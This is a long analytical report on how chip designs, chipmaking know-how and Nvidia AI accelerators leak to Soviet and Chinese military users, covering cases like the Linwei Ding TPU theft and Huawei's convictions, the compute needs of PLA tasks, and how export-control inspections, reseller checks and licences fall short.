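If a wafer goes through about 300 manufacturing steps, a success rate of 99 per cent per step leaves only 5 per cent of wafers intact, while 99.9 per cent leaves 74 per cent. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a factory that performs every step reasonably well may still produce almost no intact wafers.

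The work did teach Soviet engineers to make their own variants. The Soviet Union made equivalents of only three of the ten chips that Texas Instruments later added to the series, but the Soviet series included 11 chips with no American counterpart.

The first six Soviet chips match the six American ones function for function, which is strong evidence of copying. The evidence of a military role is weaker. The Fryazino factory's full name was the Experimental Demonstration Plant of Special-Purpose Semiconductor Devices, and "special-purpose" suggests defence customers but doesn't establish which equipment used the chips.

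### Pirated computers and the Farewell papers

The Soviet Union copied whole computers too. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) describes how Soviet industry pirated the design of IBM's System/360 for its Ryad machines. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 and the first Ryads appeared in the early 1970s, so the lag was again about seven or eight years.

Copying the design did not solve the production problem. In 1970 the state planning committee called for a 260 per cent increase in computer output over five years, which the industry could not achieve. The government turned to buying Western computers, which the easing of Cold War tensions had made possible, and stopped most independent development. It also stepped up theft in case the West stopped selling. In Leese's account, this left the country dependent on foreign technology and badly placed when the United States tightened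 its controls in the 1980s.

Some American officials thought the strategy worked better than that. Leese cites Eugene Poteat, a former senior CIA official, who wrote that theft saved the Soviets research costs and let them keep pace early in the Cold War. A 1973 report by the research organisation RAND found that purchases, illegal transfers and espionage had narrowed the computer gap. These views are compatible with Leese's. Copying can keep a country a few years behind the leader instead of 20, but the gap grows again if the leader speeds up or the country runs out of things to copy. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, privately told an American visitor that his country could not match American weapons "for a generation or two" because it lacked computers.

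The scale of the theft became clearer in 1981. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who collected scientific intelligence and secretly worked for France under the code name Farewell, handed over a list of the KGB's targets and details of how far it had penetrated Western technology companies. This material was much better evidence of a state programme than a single copied chip, because it came from inside the organisation that did the collecting. It showed what the KGB wanted and obtained, but not whether Soviet factories could use the stolen documents, just as a tender for an Nvidia chip does not prove that the chip was delivered.

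Stolen documents can also be false. The CIA used Vetrov's information to let the KGB steal papers falsely suggesting that the United States had solved the main technical problems of a laser weapon. A sample is harder to fake, because an engineer can switch it on and see whether it works.

In 1976 a panel led by J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, dismissed reverse engineering as an ineffective way to transfer technology. It worried more that Soviet engineers who operated and maintained advanced Western equipment would learn enough to design and manufacture their own. The panel persuaded the US government to put more emphasis on controlling know-how than on controlling goods.

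### Copying the machine that makes the chips

In its most ambitious known copying project, China is trying to reproduce an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the equipment it most needs to make chips like the H100 efficiently. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers finished building a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

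The project recruits experts and reverse-engineers existing machines. Its recruits include recently retired Chinese-born ASML engineers, who received false names and worked alongside former colleagues also using aliases. China has offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography machine components while a camera films each desk, and earn a bonus when they succeed. The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final customer.

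People with knowledge of the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The Bucy panel would have expected this. An EUV machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and directs the resulting light with mirrors that take months to make. An engineer can measure a mirror's shape, but that doesn't show which polishing methods failed, which someone who has built one would know.

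Only anonymous sources describe the prototype. Other parts of the account have support in public records, including job advertisements, auctions of old ASML equipment, and eight patents on EUV light sources from a team led by Lin Nan, a former head of light source technology at ASML. These records show that China is recruiting and doing research in the field, but not that the Shenzhen machine works.

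They also do not show a military role. Reuters describes a government project that Huawei helps to coordinate and that officials classify as a matter of national security. China could use the resulting chips in weapons, phones or data centres. To link the project to the PLA, an investigator would need evidence of military funding, staff from a military institute or an order for military chips.

It is also unclear how much of the project is illegal. Hiring a retired engineer is usually lawful, but using a former employer's trade secrets is not. ASML's staff sign confidentiality agreements, which are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 ASML won $845 million from a former engineer it had accused of stealing secrets. He declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still works in Beijing with government support.

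#### How far the project has got

The government aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Commercial production is much harder. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, take the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when China will produce EUV machines commercially. They note that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each machine has more than 100,000 components.

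ASML's history suggests that even the late 2030s could be optimistic. The company built its first working prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines reached the market in 2019. If China also took 18 years from its 2025 prototype, its chips would reach the market in 2043. But China already knows that the method works and can study finished machines, so it should be able to avoid some of ASML's dead ends.

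News since the Reuters report supports the slower estimates. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had still made no chips. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more, so all else equal, each exposure would take at least about 17 times as long with the Chinese source. The Shenzhen machine may have a different, stronger source. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also concludes that China has a long way to go.

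China is closer to copying the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which SMIC uses for its best chips. Reuters reported in July 2026 that China had started producing its own immersion DUV tools, which project light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns. A month earlier, Low and colleagues had estimated that China would reach commercial-scale production of such tools in the mid-2030s. Both claims can be right, because China's target, according to James, is five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

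Even these machines may depend on foreign parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that the main Huawei-backed DUV machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. If the lenses come from old ASML machines, China needs a used machine for each new one, so the supply of used machines limits how many it can build. Counting only machines built entirely from Chinese parts would measure progress better than counting all Chinese-made machines.

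### Linwei Ding and Google's AI chip secrets

The case that comes closest to the theft of a US AI chip design concerns Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI accelerator Google developed for its own data centres. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied confidential files from the company's network to a personal account between May 2022 and about April 2023.

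Reports differ on the number of files. Prosecutors first said there were more than 500, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*, published in February 2025, gives a figure above 1,000. The evidence at trial ran to more than 2,000 pages, which does not contradict the other figures because it counts pages rather than files.

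According to US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files contained detailed information about the following:

- the architecture and functions of TPU chips and systems
- Google's systems built around graphics processors (GPUs)
- the software that lets the chips communicate and coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer
- the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed for fast links between machines

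Much of this would be useful even to someone who already had a TPU. A microscope can reveal a chip's circuits but not the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. Google also rented out its data-centre TPUs at the time rather than selling them, so anyone wanting to copy one could not simply buy it.

Ding planned to use the material commercially. In 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, while still at Google. He pitched investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

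#### Why the espionage verdict did not stand

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

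The two offences differ in who benefits. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found too little evidence of that. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China achieve computing power "on par with the international level". They also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom machine-learning chips. But Ding applied to the programme in late 2023, months after he copied the files from Google's network, which may have weakened the link between the theft and the state.

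The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each trade-secret count carried up to ten years. Ding must also pay about $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000.

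The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from significant theft. The department can make such a finding without a trial, so the sanctions are weaker evidence than the seven remaining convictions. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

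The convictions establish that someone took secrets about a US AI chip and planned to use them in China, but not that anyone there built a chip or a supercomputer from them. A state-controlled entity also isn't necessarily military. Even a successful appeal on the espionage counts would not prove that the PLA had a role, because the law requires a benefit to a foreign government, not specifically to its armed forces.

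### Huawei's convictions

On 24 November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts. The company designs China's leading alternatives to Nvidia's AI chips, so it would be easy to take the verdict as proof that it stole their design. The case was about something else. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, describe the main allegations of theft:

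- Huawei sold internet routers that contained source code copied from a competitor.
- Someone working for Huawei slipped into a competitor's booth at a Chicago trade show and photographed the circuits inside a networking device.
- A Huawei worker took a robotic arm from a competitor's laboratory so that it could be photographed and measured.

*Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) reports that the code came from Cisco and the equipment-testing robot from T-Mobile. Court records also list Motorola Solutions, Fujitsu and Quintel USA as victims. None of the items described is an AI chip. Prosecutors first announced charges in early 2019, before Nvidia had released even the A100.

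The convictions cover conspiracy to steal trade secrets, bank fraud, wire fraud and sanctions violations. The sanctions violations concern business in countries such as Iran and North Korea, and none of the reported allegations involve supplying those countries' armed forces with AI chips. A conspiracy conviction requires an agreement to steal, so it does not by itself show that the jury accepted every alleged theft.

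The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that prosecutors had used to portray the company as a criminal enterprise. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, argued that prosecutors had built a story about a company of more than 200,000 people from a few isolated incidents. He said that much of the supposedly secret material was already public, that the Cisco code was more than two decades old, and that Huawei had recalled the routers. Huawei plans to appeal, and the court is due to sentence the company in September 2027.

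The verdict still makes an allegation that Huawei stole chip technology harder to dismiss as implausible. But an investigator would need separate evidence about the chip in question.

TSMC made nearly three million AI dies for Huawei in breach of US controls. This case is more directly relevant, but Huawei designed the dies itself, so they are not copies of US chips. They probably still gave China far more computing power than Ding's files did. They are evidence of military use only if someone can trace particular chips to a military customer.

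### How to recognise a copied AI chip

None of these cases involves a foreign military copying a modern US AI accelerator. To prove such copying, an investigator would have to show that the chip is a copy and that a military made or commissioned it.

A similar purpose or speed is poor evidence of copying, because engineers designing chips for the same task often arrive at similar arrangements independently. The ability to run Nvidia's software is also weak evidence, because a company can make a compatible chip without knowing how Nvidia's circuits work. Even photographs of the die can mislead, because a Chinese foundry would need a new layout to make Nvidia's design, and the result might not look like the original. A chip that looked exactly like an H100 would more likely be a smuggled H100 with a new label than a copy.

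| Finding | Most likely meaning | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar functions and speed | Competition in the same market | A copied design |
| Identical layout and TSMC's manufacturing process | A genuine Nvidia die with a new label | Unauthorised production at TSMC |
| The same circuits in a new layout from a Chinese foundry | A copied or stolen design | A licensed design |
| The same rare hardware errors | Shared circuits | Both firms licensed the same component |
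| A military contract to extract a named chip's circuits | An attempt to study the chip | A search for backdoors |

Shared mistakes are among the best signs of copying, because engineers working independently have no reason to make the same ones. Suppose that a separate design team had a 1 per cent chance of making any particular error that Nvidia made. The chance of its making the same five errors would be:

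0.01^5 = 1 in 10 billion

This assumes that the errors are independent. The figure would be meaningless if all five were in a memory controller that both companies bought from the same supplier, so an investigator should look for errors in circuits Nvidia designed itself.

The errors can also help show how the copier got the design. A chip copied from microscope images might contain new mistakes, such as a missing connection. A chip made from stolen files is more likely to reproduce the original's internal identification codes and test circuits exactly. The distinction matters in court because usually only the theft of files is a crime.

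Showing that a military commissioned a copy requires separate evidence, such as a contract between an army institute and the foundry, or working drawings that name both the American chip and the unit that ordered the copy. Finding the copied chip in a recovered weapon would prove military use, but not that the military commissioned it, because the military might have bought it from a civilian company.

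A copy of a recent chip might not exist yet even if a military is trying to make one. If a laboratory obtained an H100 in 2022 and needed as long as the Soviet engineers did to copy the SN-51, it would start production in 2029. China has working foundries, which the Soviet engineers lacked, but the H100, with 80 billion transistors, is far more complex than the SN-51, a simple logic chip.

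## Weighing the military effect

A leaked chip affects a military only if it allows something that would otherwise have been impossible, slower or more expensive. Whether it does depends first on the task. A military may want to train a program to recognise objects in photographs, or to train one of the largest language models, which takes more than 100 million times as many calculations.

### How much computing military tasks need

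The table gives rough figures for six jobs. DeepSeek published the hardware and training time for its V3 model, and Epoch AI estimated the total for xAI's Grok 4. The figures for the other training jobs are based on the assumption that chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Task | Computing needed | Hardware that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting objects in a drone's video | Under 1 trillion operations per second | Part of one Jetson |
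| Trying every eight-character password | 6.6 × 10^15 guesses | 32 A100s for about 35 minutes |
| Training a standard image-recognition network | 3 × 10^18 operations | One A100 for under a day |
| Fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion parameters | 4 × 10^20 operations | Eight H200s for a day and a half |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 operations | 2,048 H800s for two months |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 operations | 100,000 H100s for five months |

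**Drone guidance.** The smaller versions of YOLOv8, a popular open-source object detector, perform about 9 billion to 29 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, they use less than 2 per cent of the 67 trillion operations a second that Nvidia lists for its Jetson Orin Nano kit. Huawei's Ascend 310, a small chip for cameras and robots, can perform about 20 trillion a second, so a drone maker could switch to it after rewriting some software.

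Large language models do not fit on such hardware. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes PLA researchers who hope to run DeepSeek's models on drones. Experts at a PLA artillery academy thought the R1 model too big for small platforms, and the article calls V3 a more compact alternative, but both models have 671 billion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits each, the parameters would take up about 336 gigabytes, and the Jetson kit has 8 gigabytes of memory.

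**Password cracking.** The Beijing cyber unit that wanted four A100 servers to run hashcat would have had 32 chips if each server held eight. An A100 can test roughly 100 billion guesses a second against NTLM, a fast scheme that Windows uses to store passwords. Each extra character multiplies the work by 95, so the 32 chips would need more than two days to try every nine-character password and about seven months to try every ten-character one. Gaming cards of the same generation are about as fast, because hashcat doesn't use the matrix circuits that give AI chips their high performance ratings.

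**Image and signal analysis.** Reuters (2025) reported that the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent in June 2025 for a system that detects targets in satellite or aerial images, and that the university said it had used A100s for training. Training such a system might take a hundred times as much computation as training the standard network in the table, but eight A100s would still finish in a few days. Programs that classify radio or radar signals are usually no larger.

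**Weapons simulation.** The 24 A100s that Northwestern Polytechnical rented for structural and fluid simulations can perform up to 468 trillion 64-bit operations a second. On paper, that is faster than BlueGene/L, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2005, which an American laboratory used to simulate nuclear weapons. But China has reportedly built its own supercomputers that are more than 2,000 times as fast as the 24 chips.

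Some simulation jobs are larger. McFaul and Bresnick report that in July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide A100s or older V100s. Ten million core-hours would keep 18 servers with 64 processor cores each busy for a year.

### Sixteen H200s for seven months

Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200 rentals show how much a small buyer can do. If the university used all 16 chips continuously at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the total would be:

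16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 18.4 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 operations

Training Grok 4 took about 4,300 times as much computing as the 16 rented chips provide, so they would have needed around 2,500 years to train it. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the computing used to train frontier models, the most capable at a given time, has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a frontier training run in December 2026 would use nearly 4 × 10^27 operations, more than 30,000 times what the rentals provide.

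Compared with other jobs, the same 16 chips look powerful. They could do more than a third of the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. They could also fine-tune existing models many times over. A common rule of thumb for the work is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, so the university could do it about 280 times. A billion tokens is several thousand books, probably more text than is available on most specialised military subjects.

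### Two readings of the same numbers

Most purchases researchers have documented are small. In its July 2026 review, The Wire China found that contracts between Nvidia's partners and blacklisted or military-linked buyers averaged 1.7 million yuan, about $250,000. At the prices universities paid in 2026, that would buy four H200s or about 20 A100s, though the records don't show that every contract included Nvidia products.

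If all known military-linked purchases added up to the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, they would be 0.15 per cent of the 660,000 that Epoch estimates smugglers brought into China. They would be 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips on which advanced AI systems typically run, according to Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo. These comparisons would make the leak look trivial.

The same numbers may look more alarming when the chips are compared with the jobs the buyers described. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s to model radar and infrared signatures was asking for only 0.016 per cent of Rizzo's 100,000, but that was all it thought it needed. The known purchases are also a minimum, and diverting another 1 per cent of the smuggled chips would make the total several times larger.

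It is therefore more useful to ask which tasks a given number of chips makes possible. A thousand H100s would take too long to train a frontier model, but they would be enough for nearly every task that the PLA's tenders describe.

Two contracts are exceptions to the pattern of scattered small orders. The National University of Defense Technology's 474-node cluster could hold more accelerators than DeepSeek used to train V3, though the chips may be much weaker. WireScreen also found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a Chinese computing company, a 20 million yuan agreement for chip-hours. At the rate Northwestern Polytechnical paid, that would buy 1.85 million H200-hours, about two-thirds of the chip time in V3's final training run. WireScreen's announcement doesn't identify the chips, and the military may not use the agreement's full value.

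### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia says China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no more sense for the PLA to rely on American chips than for the Pentagon to rely on Chinese ones. Rizzo told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand products don't "enable anything new". He added that using restricted chips for military applications would be "a nonstarter, without support, software or maintenance".

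Some independent evidence supports the company. *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025), a commentary by an electrical engineering professor at the University of Illinois, also rejects the claim that the controls keep China from building threatening military systems. Cheung and Lau found that 100 Trust, which has one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors and advertises their domestic origin.

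Beijing also distrusts American hardware. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's review of Chinese commentary on the H200, reports fears that foreign chips might contain tracking or shutdown functions. These fears are a good reason to keep Nvidia chips out of a command network, but they matter less for an offline machine that trains an image detector.

Rizzo's point about support is weak because Hashcat and most AI software are free, and a buyer can download Nvidia's programming tools without a service contract. The Rocket Force university evidently trained its detector without Nvidia's help. Broken chips are a cost for anyone running a large cluster, but a laboratory with eight chips can buy a spare.

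His figure of 100,000 chips describes the largest commercial systems. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and PLA tenders mention its models more often than any others. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen.

### The argument for controls

Defenders of the controls reply that American chips are better than Chinese ones, that China doesn't have enough of either, and that the companies using them serve the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick, who make this case in the most detail, argue that China's best models come from commercial laboratories rather than the government, so slowing those laboratories also slows the PLA.

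PLA procurement records show demand for Chinese AI models, many of them trained on American chips, but not how well the resulting systems work. One unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province sought a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions, and a further request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack".

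*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, draws the broadest conclusion and calls for a ban on selling advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. A ban would make sense if any addition to China's computing power eventually helped its armed forces, but the benefit may be very small. Chips used to recommend videos, for example, add to China's computing power without making its missiles more accurate.

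In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, little more than 1 per cent of the three million.

### Slowing the whole industry

A third view is that controls can't stop the PLA from getting a few hundred chips, and are worthwhile only because they slow China's AI industry as a whole. It has its roots in a 2022 study of PLA purchases, in which CSET researchers concluded that a crackdown on military suppliers and an embargo on AI chips for all of China both had serious limitations and could prove counterproductive. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless chose controls on the whole country later that year.

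People who hold this view aren't troubled by every smuggled server. One analyst told The Cipher Brief that the controls are still effective "even with the level of smuggling we see today". Losing several hundred thousand chips is a partial failure if the aim is to deny China millions, but a single suitcase of chips can defeat the controls if the aim is to keep sixteen from a missile laboratory.

The weakness of this position is that it removes the simplest justification for the controls. BIS describes them as a military measure, but if this position is right, they mostly burden civilian companies, and their military benefit is indirect and comes late.

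### What Huawei can supply

Nvidia's claim about domestic chips depends mostly on Huawei, whose output is hard to measure. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to The Decoder, twice the number in the Council on Foreign Relations' median case. For 2026, KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* reported a target of 600,000 for the 910C alone, while the Council assumed 1 million AI chips in all. SemiAnalysis now expects Huawei to make millions of chips this year, according to The New York Times.

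Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100 and expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power this year. It also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The gap with older Nvidia chips is smaller on specifications alone. The Institute for Progress found that the H200 has only about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, but that Huawei's software is less reliable, especially in large clusters.

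China has no surplus of AI chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei can't meet demand and recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent. Extra supply is slow to arrive because an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from raw wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

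The PLA, however, doesn't have to wait behind other buyers for chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. If each is about half as fast as an H100, the government could match 1,000 H100s by reassigning 2,000 of the Ascend chips, just over 1 per cent of the total. Nvidia is probably right that China could equip its military with domestic AI chips, at least for small and medium-sized jobs.

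Replacing Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascends is much harder at the frontier. Replacing 100,000 H100s would take 200,000 Ascends, a fifth of Huawei's annual output if it makes 1 million a year. The Ascends would also have to work together without constant failures. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mainly to run them.

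### Why the PLA still asks for Nvidia

If Chinese chips were good enough for every military job, the PLA should have stopped asking for American ones, especially since Chinese rules favour domestic products. In September 2025 China's internet regulator ordered large internet companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. In May 2026 two Chinese security agencies published their first list of "secure and reliable" AI chips. All nine are Chinese, including Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) describes certification as a passport into critical sectors.

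Requests for Nvidia chips continued anyway. McFaul and Bresnick's records run into 2026, and one from July 2025 is a request for a server with H20s for simulation. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its H200s five months after the list appeared. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons that mentioned A100s, and 15 AI-related ones that mentioned Huawei's Ascends, in filings from the two years to October 2025.

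The patents show a preference for Nvidia chips, or perhaps a habit of using them, rather than a need for them. Some of the A100s may have been in Chinese laboratories since before the controls. Researchers also have years of programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei says that 5,270 developers a month are active on its AI chip platform, while Nvidia says it has millions of developers. For a small laboratory, a second-hand A100 may cost less than months of reprogramming.

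For simulation, the preference also has a technical basis, because Ascend chips are built for low-precision AI arithmetic. A laboratory that needs 64-bit arithmetic could use DCU chips from the Chinese firm Hygon, one of which is on the government's list.

### What could the PLA not have done?

Measuring the effect of the leaked chips requires comparing what the PLA achieved with them to what it would have achieved with the best available substitute. No public study has made this comparison for a particular weapon or unit, but there is some indirect evidence.

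In the most direct testimony from inside the PLA, Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". He had reasons to play down the damage, so the admission carries some weight, but he gave no example of a project that stopped.

Costello told The New York Times that, besides relisting failed tenders, the PLA lowered some of its technical requirements after the controls. This suggests that the PLA probably had a reason for wanting the better chips but could do at least part of the job without them. Researchers could test this by matching each failed tender with the unit's next award, then recording the length of the delay and whether the replacement was a Huawei chip or a slower Nvidia one.

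In some cases a substitute for US chips appears to exist already. Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems to military vehicles, claims in a promotional paper that its Huawei-based technology rapidly identifies targets in satellite images. The Rocket Force university used A100s for a similar task.

Chip speed can matter less when a system on slower chips would still be much faster than human planners. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and its article doesn't identify the chips. On chips half as fast, the system would take 96 seconds and still save planners almost 48 hours.

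Another military cyber unit ordered A100s and A800s in 2023, together with security equipment from Cisco, Fortinet and other American firms. WireScreen thinks the order was for a range for practising cyberattacks. The security equipment may have been harder to replace than the chips, since a unit rehearsing attacks on foreign networks needs the products those networks use.

The likeliest thing the PLA would have lacked is an equally good Chinese language model at the same date. A rough calculation shows how large that delay might be. If a country's computing power grows by a constant factor each year and it loses a fixed share, it reaches any given level later by:

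delay in years = log(1 ÷ share kept) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| Share of computing lost | Delay if computing grows 4.2 times a year | Delay if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 3 months | 7 months |
| 40 per cent | 4 months | 9 months |
| 90 per cent | 19 months | 40 months |

The one-third figure is roughly the share of China's AI computing power that Epoch attributes to smuggling. The second row uses the upper end of a CNAS estimate, cited by The Wire China, of how much of the computing power used for China's AI training in 2024 was smuggled. The last row is a hypothetical case in which China loses nearly all its American chips, legal and smuggled. Real delays could be shorter, because companies cut off from smuggled chips would rent more abroad or find more efficient methods. They could also be longer if the smuggled chips went mainly to the best laboratories.

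A delay of three to nine months would hardly matter for a missile that takes ten years to develop, but it could matter in cyber operations, where a unit can download a better model and start using it the same week.

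## Measures against leakage and how they fail

Most measures against leakage are better at catching a shipment of a thousand servers than an order for eight chips, and eight chips are enough for many military tasks.

### Inspections and the agency that carries them out

Inspectors from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can visit a foreign buyer before BIS approves an export or after the goods arrive. These visits are mainly a defence against diversion. An inspector who tests servers at random doesn't need to test them all:

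chance of missing the fraud = (1 − share of servers that are fake)^(number tested)

If a tenth of the servers are fake, testing 29 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If only one in a hundred is fake, the same chance requires testing 299. In a warehouse containing only dummy servers, like the one alleged in the Super Micro case, the first test would find a fake.

A BIS inspection shows only where the servers were that day, and a buyer who knows the date can prepare for it. BIS also depends on foreign governments, and in China its inspectors need the commerce ministry's cooperation.

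BIS is a small agency for this job. Its fiscal year 2024 budget was about $191 million for both licensing and enforcement. Company-1 alone bought servers worth 13 times that amount. The think tank CNAS has pointed out that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes growing protests from both parties over proposed cuts.

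CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that fines are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry. Large fines give established companies a reason to check their customers but do little to deter shell companies with no assets. Small resellers who get no training may not recognise a suspicious order.

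New rules add to the workload of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November remote-access rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but BIS has to process the licences and find the violations.

### Resellers and licences

Exporters must already trace end users down the supply chain, but C4ADS found gaps in enforcement. In the Chinese university purchases it studied, restricted chips often appeared as a few lines in a large order for many products. The sellers were often regional companies with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS recommends stricter checks on intermediaries and closer work with governments in Southeast Asia.

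A good reseller check records each chip's serial number and the name of each later buyer. It works only on resellers subject to American pressure, which may not include a small shop in Xi'an. BIS can put the shop on the Entity List, but its owner can register a new company.

A licence requirement lets BIS refuse a sale before the chip ships. Since November, exporters have needed licences for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries, so a sale to a shell buyer there needs approval from BIS as well as the seller. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have US headquarters or a US parent company, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. However, a US buyer can still be dishonest. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty to smuggling.

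These measures largely burden legitimate trade. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia. He supports safeguards but worries about "vilifying an entire region", because customers who had already passed background checks now face additional compliance requirements.

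Licence conditions, such as those in the January 2026 H200 rule, apply after the sale. They fail if a licensed H200 ends up at a blacklisted university. The serial number would then at least lead to a company that signed a certificate, whereas the papers for a smuggled chip may name only a shell company.

### Customer checks by cloud firms

A data-centre operator has the best chance of noticing a military customer who rents computing. The November rule gives operators abroad a reason to find out where each customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A thorough operator would also check whose bank account pays the bills and who the customer resells computing to.

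Usage records can help show what a customer is doing without anyone reading the customer's data. A customer billed for keeping 2,000 chips busy for two months is probably training a large model. A bill for eight chips is much less informative, because civilian and military simulations can cost the same.

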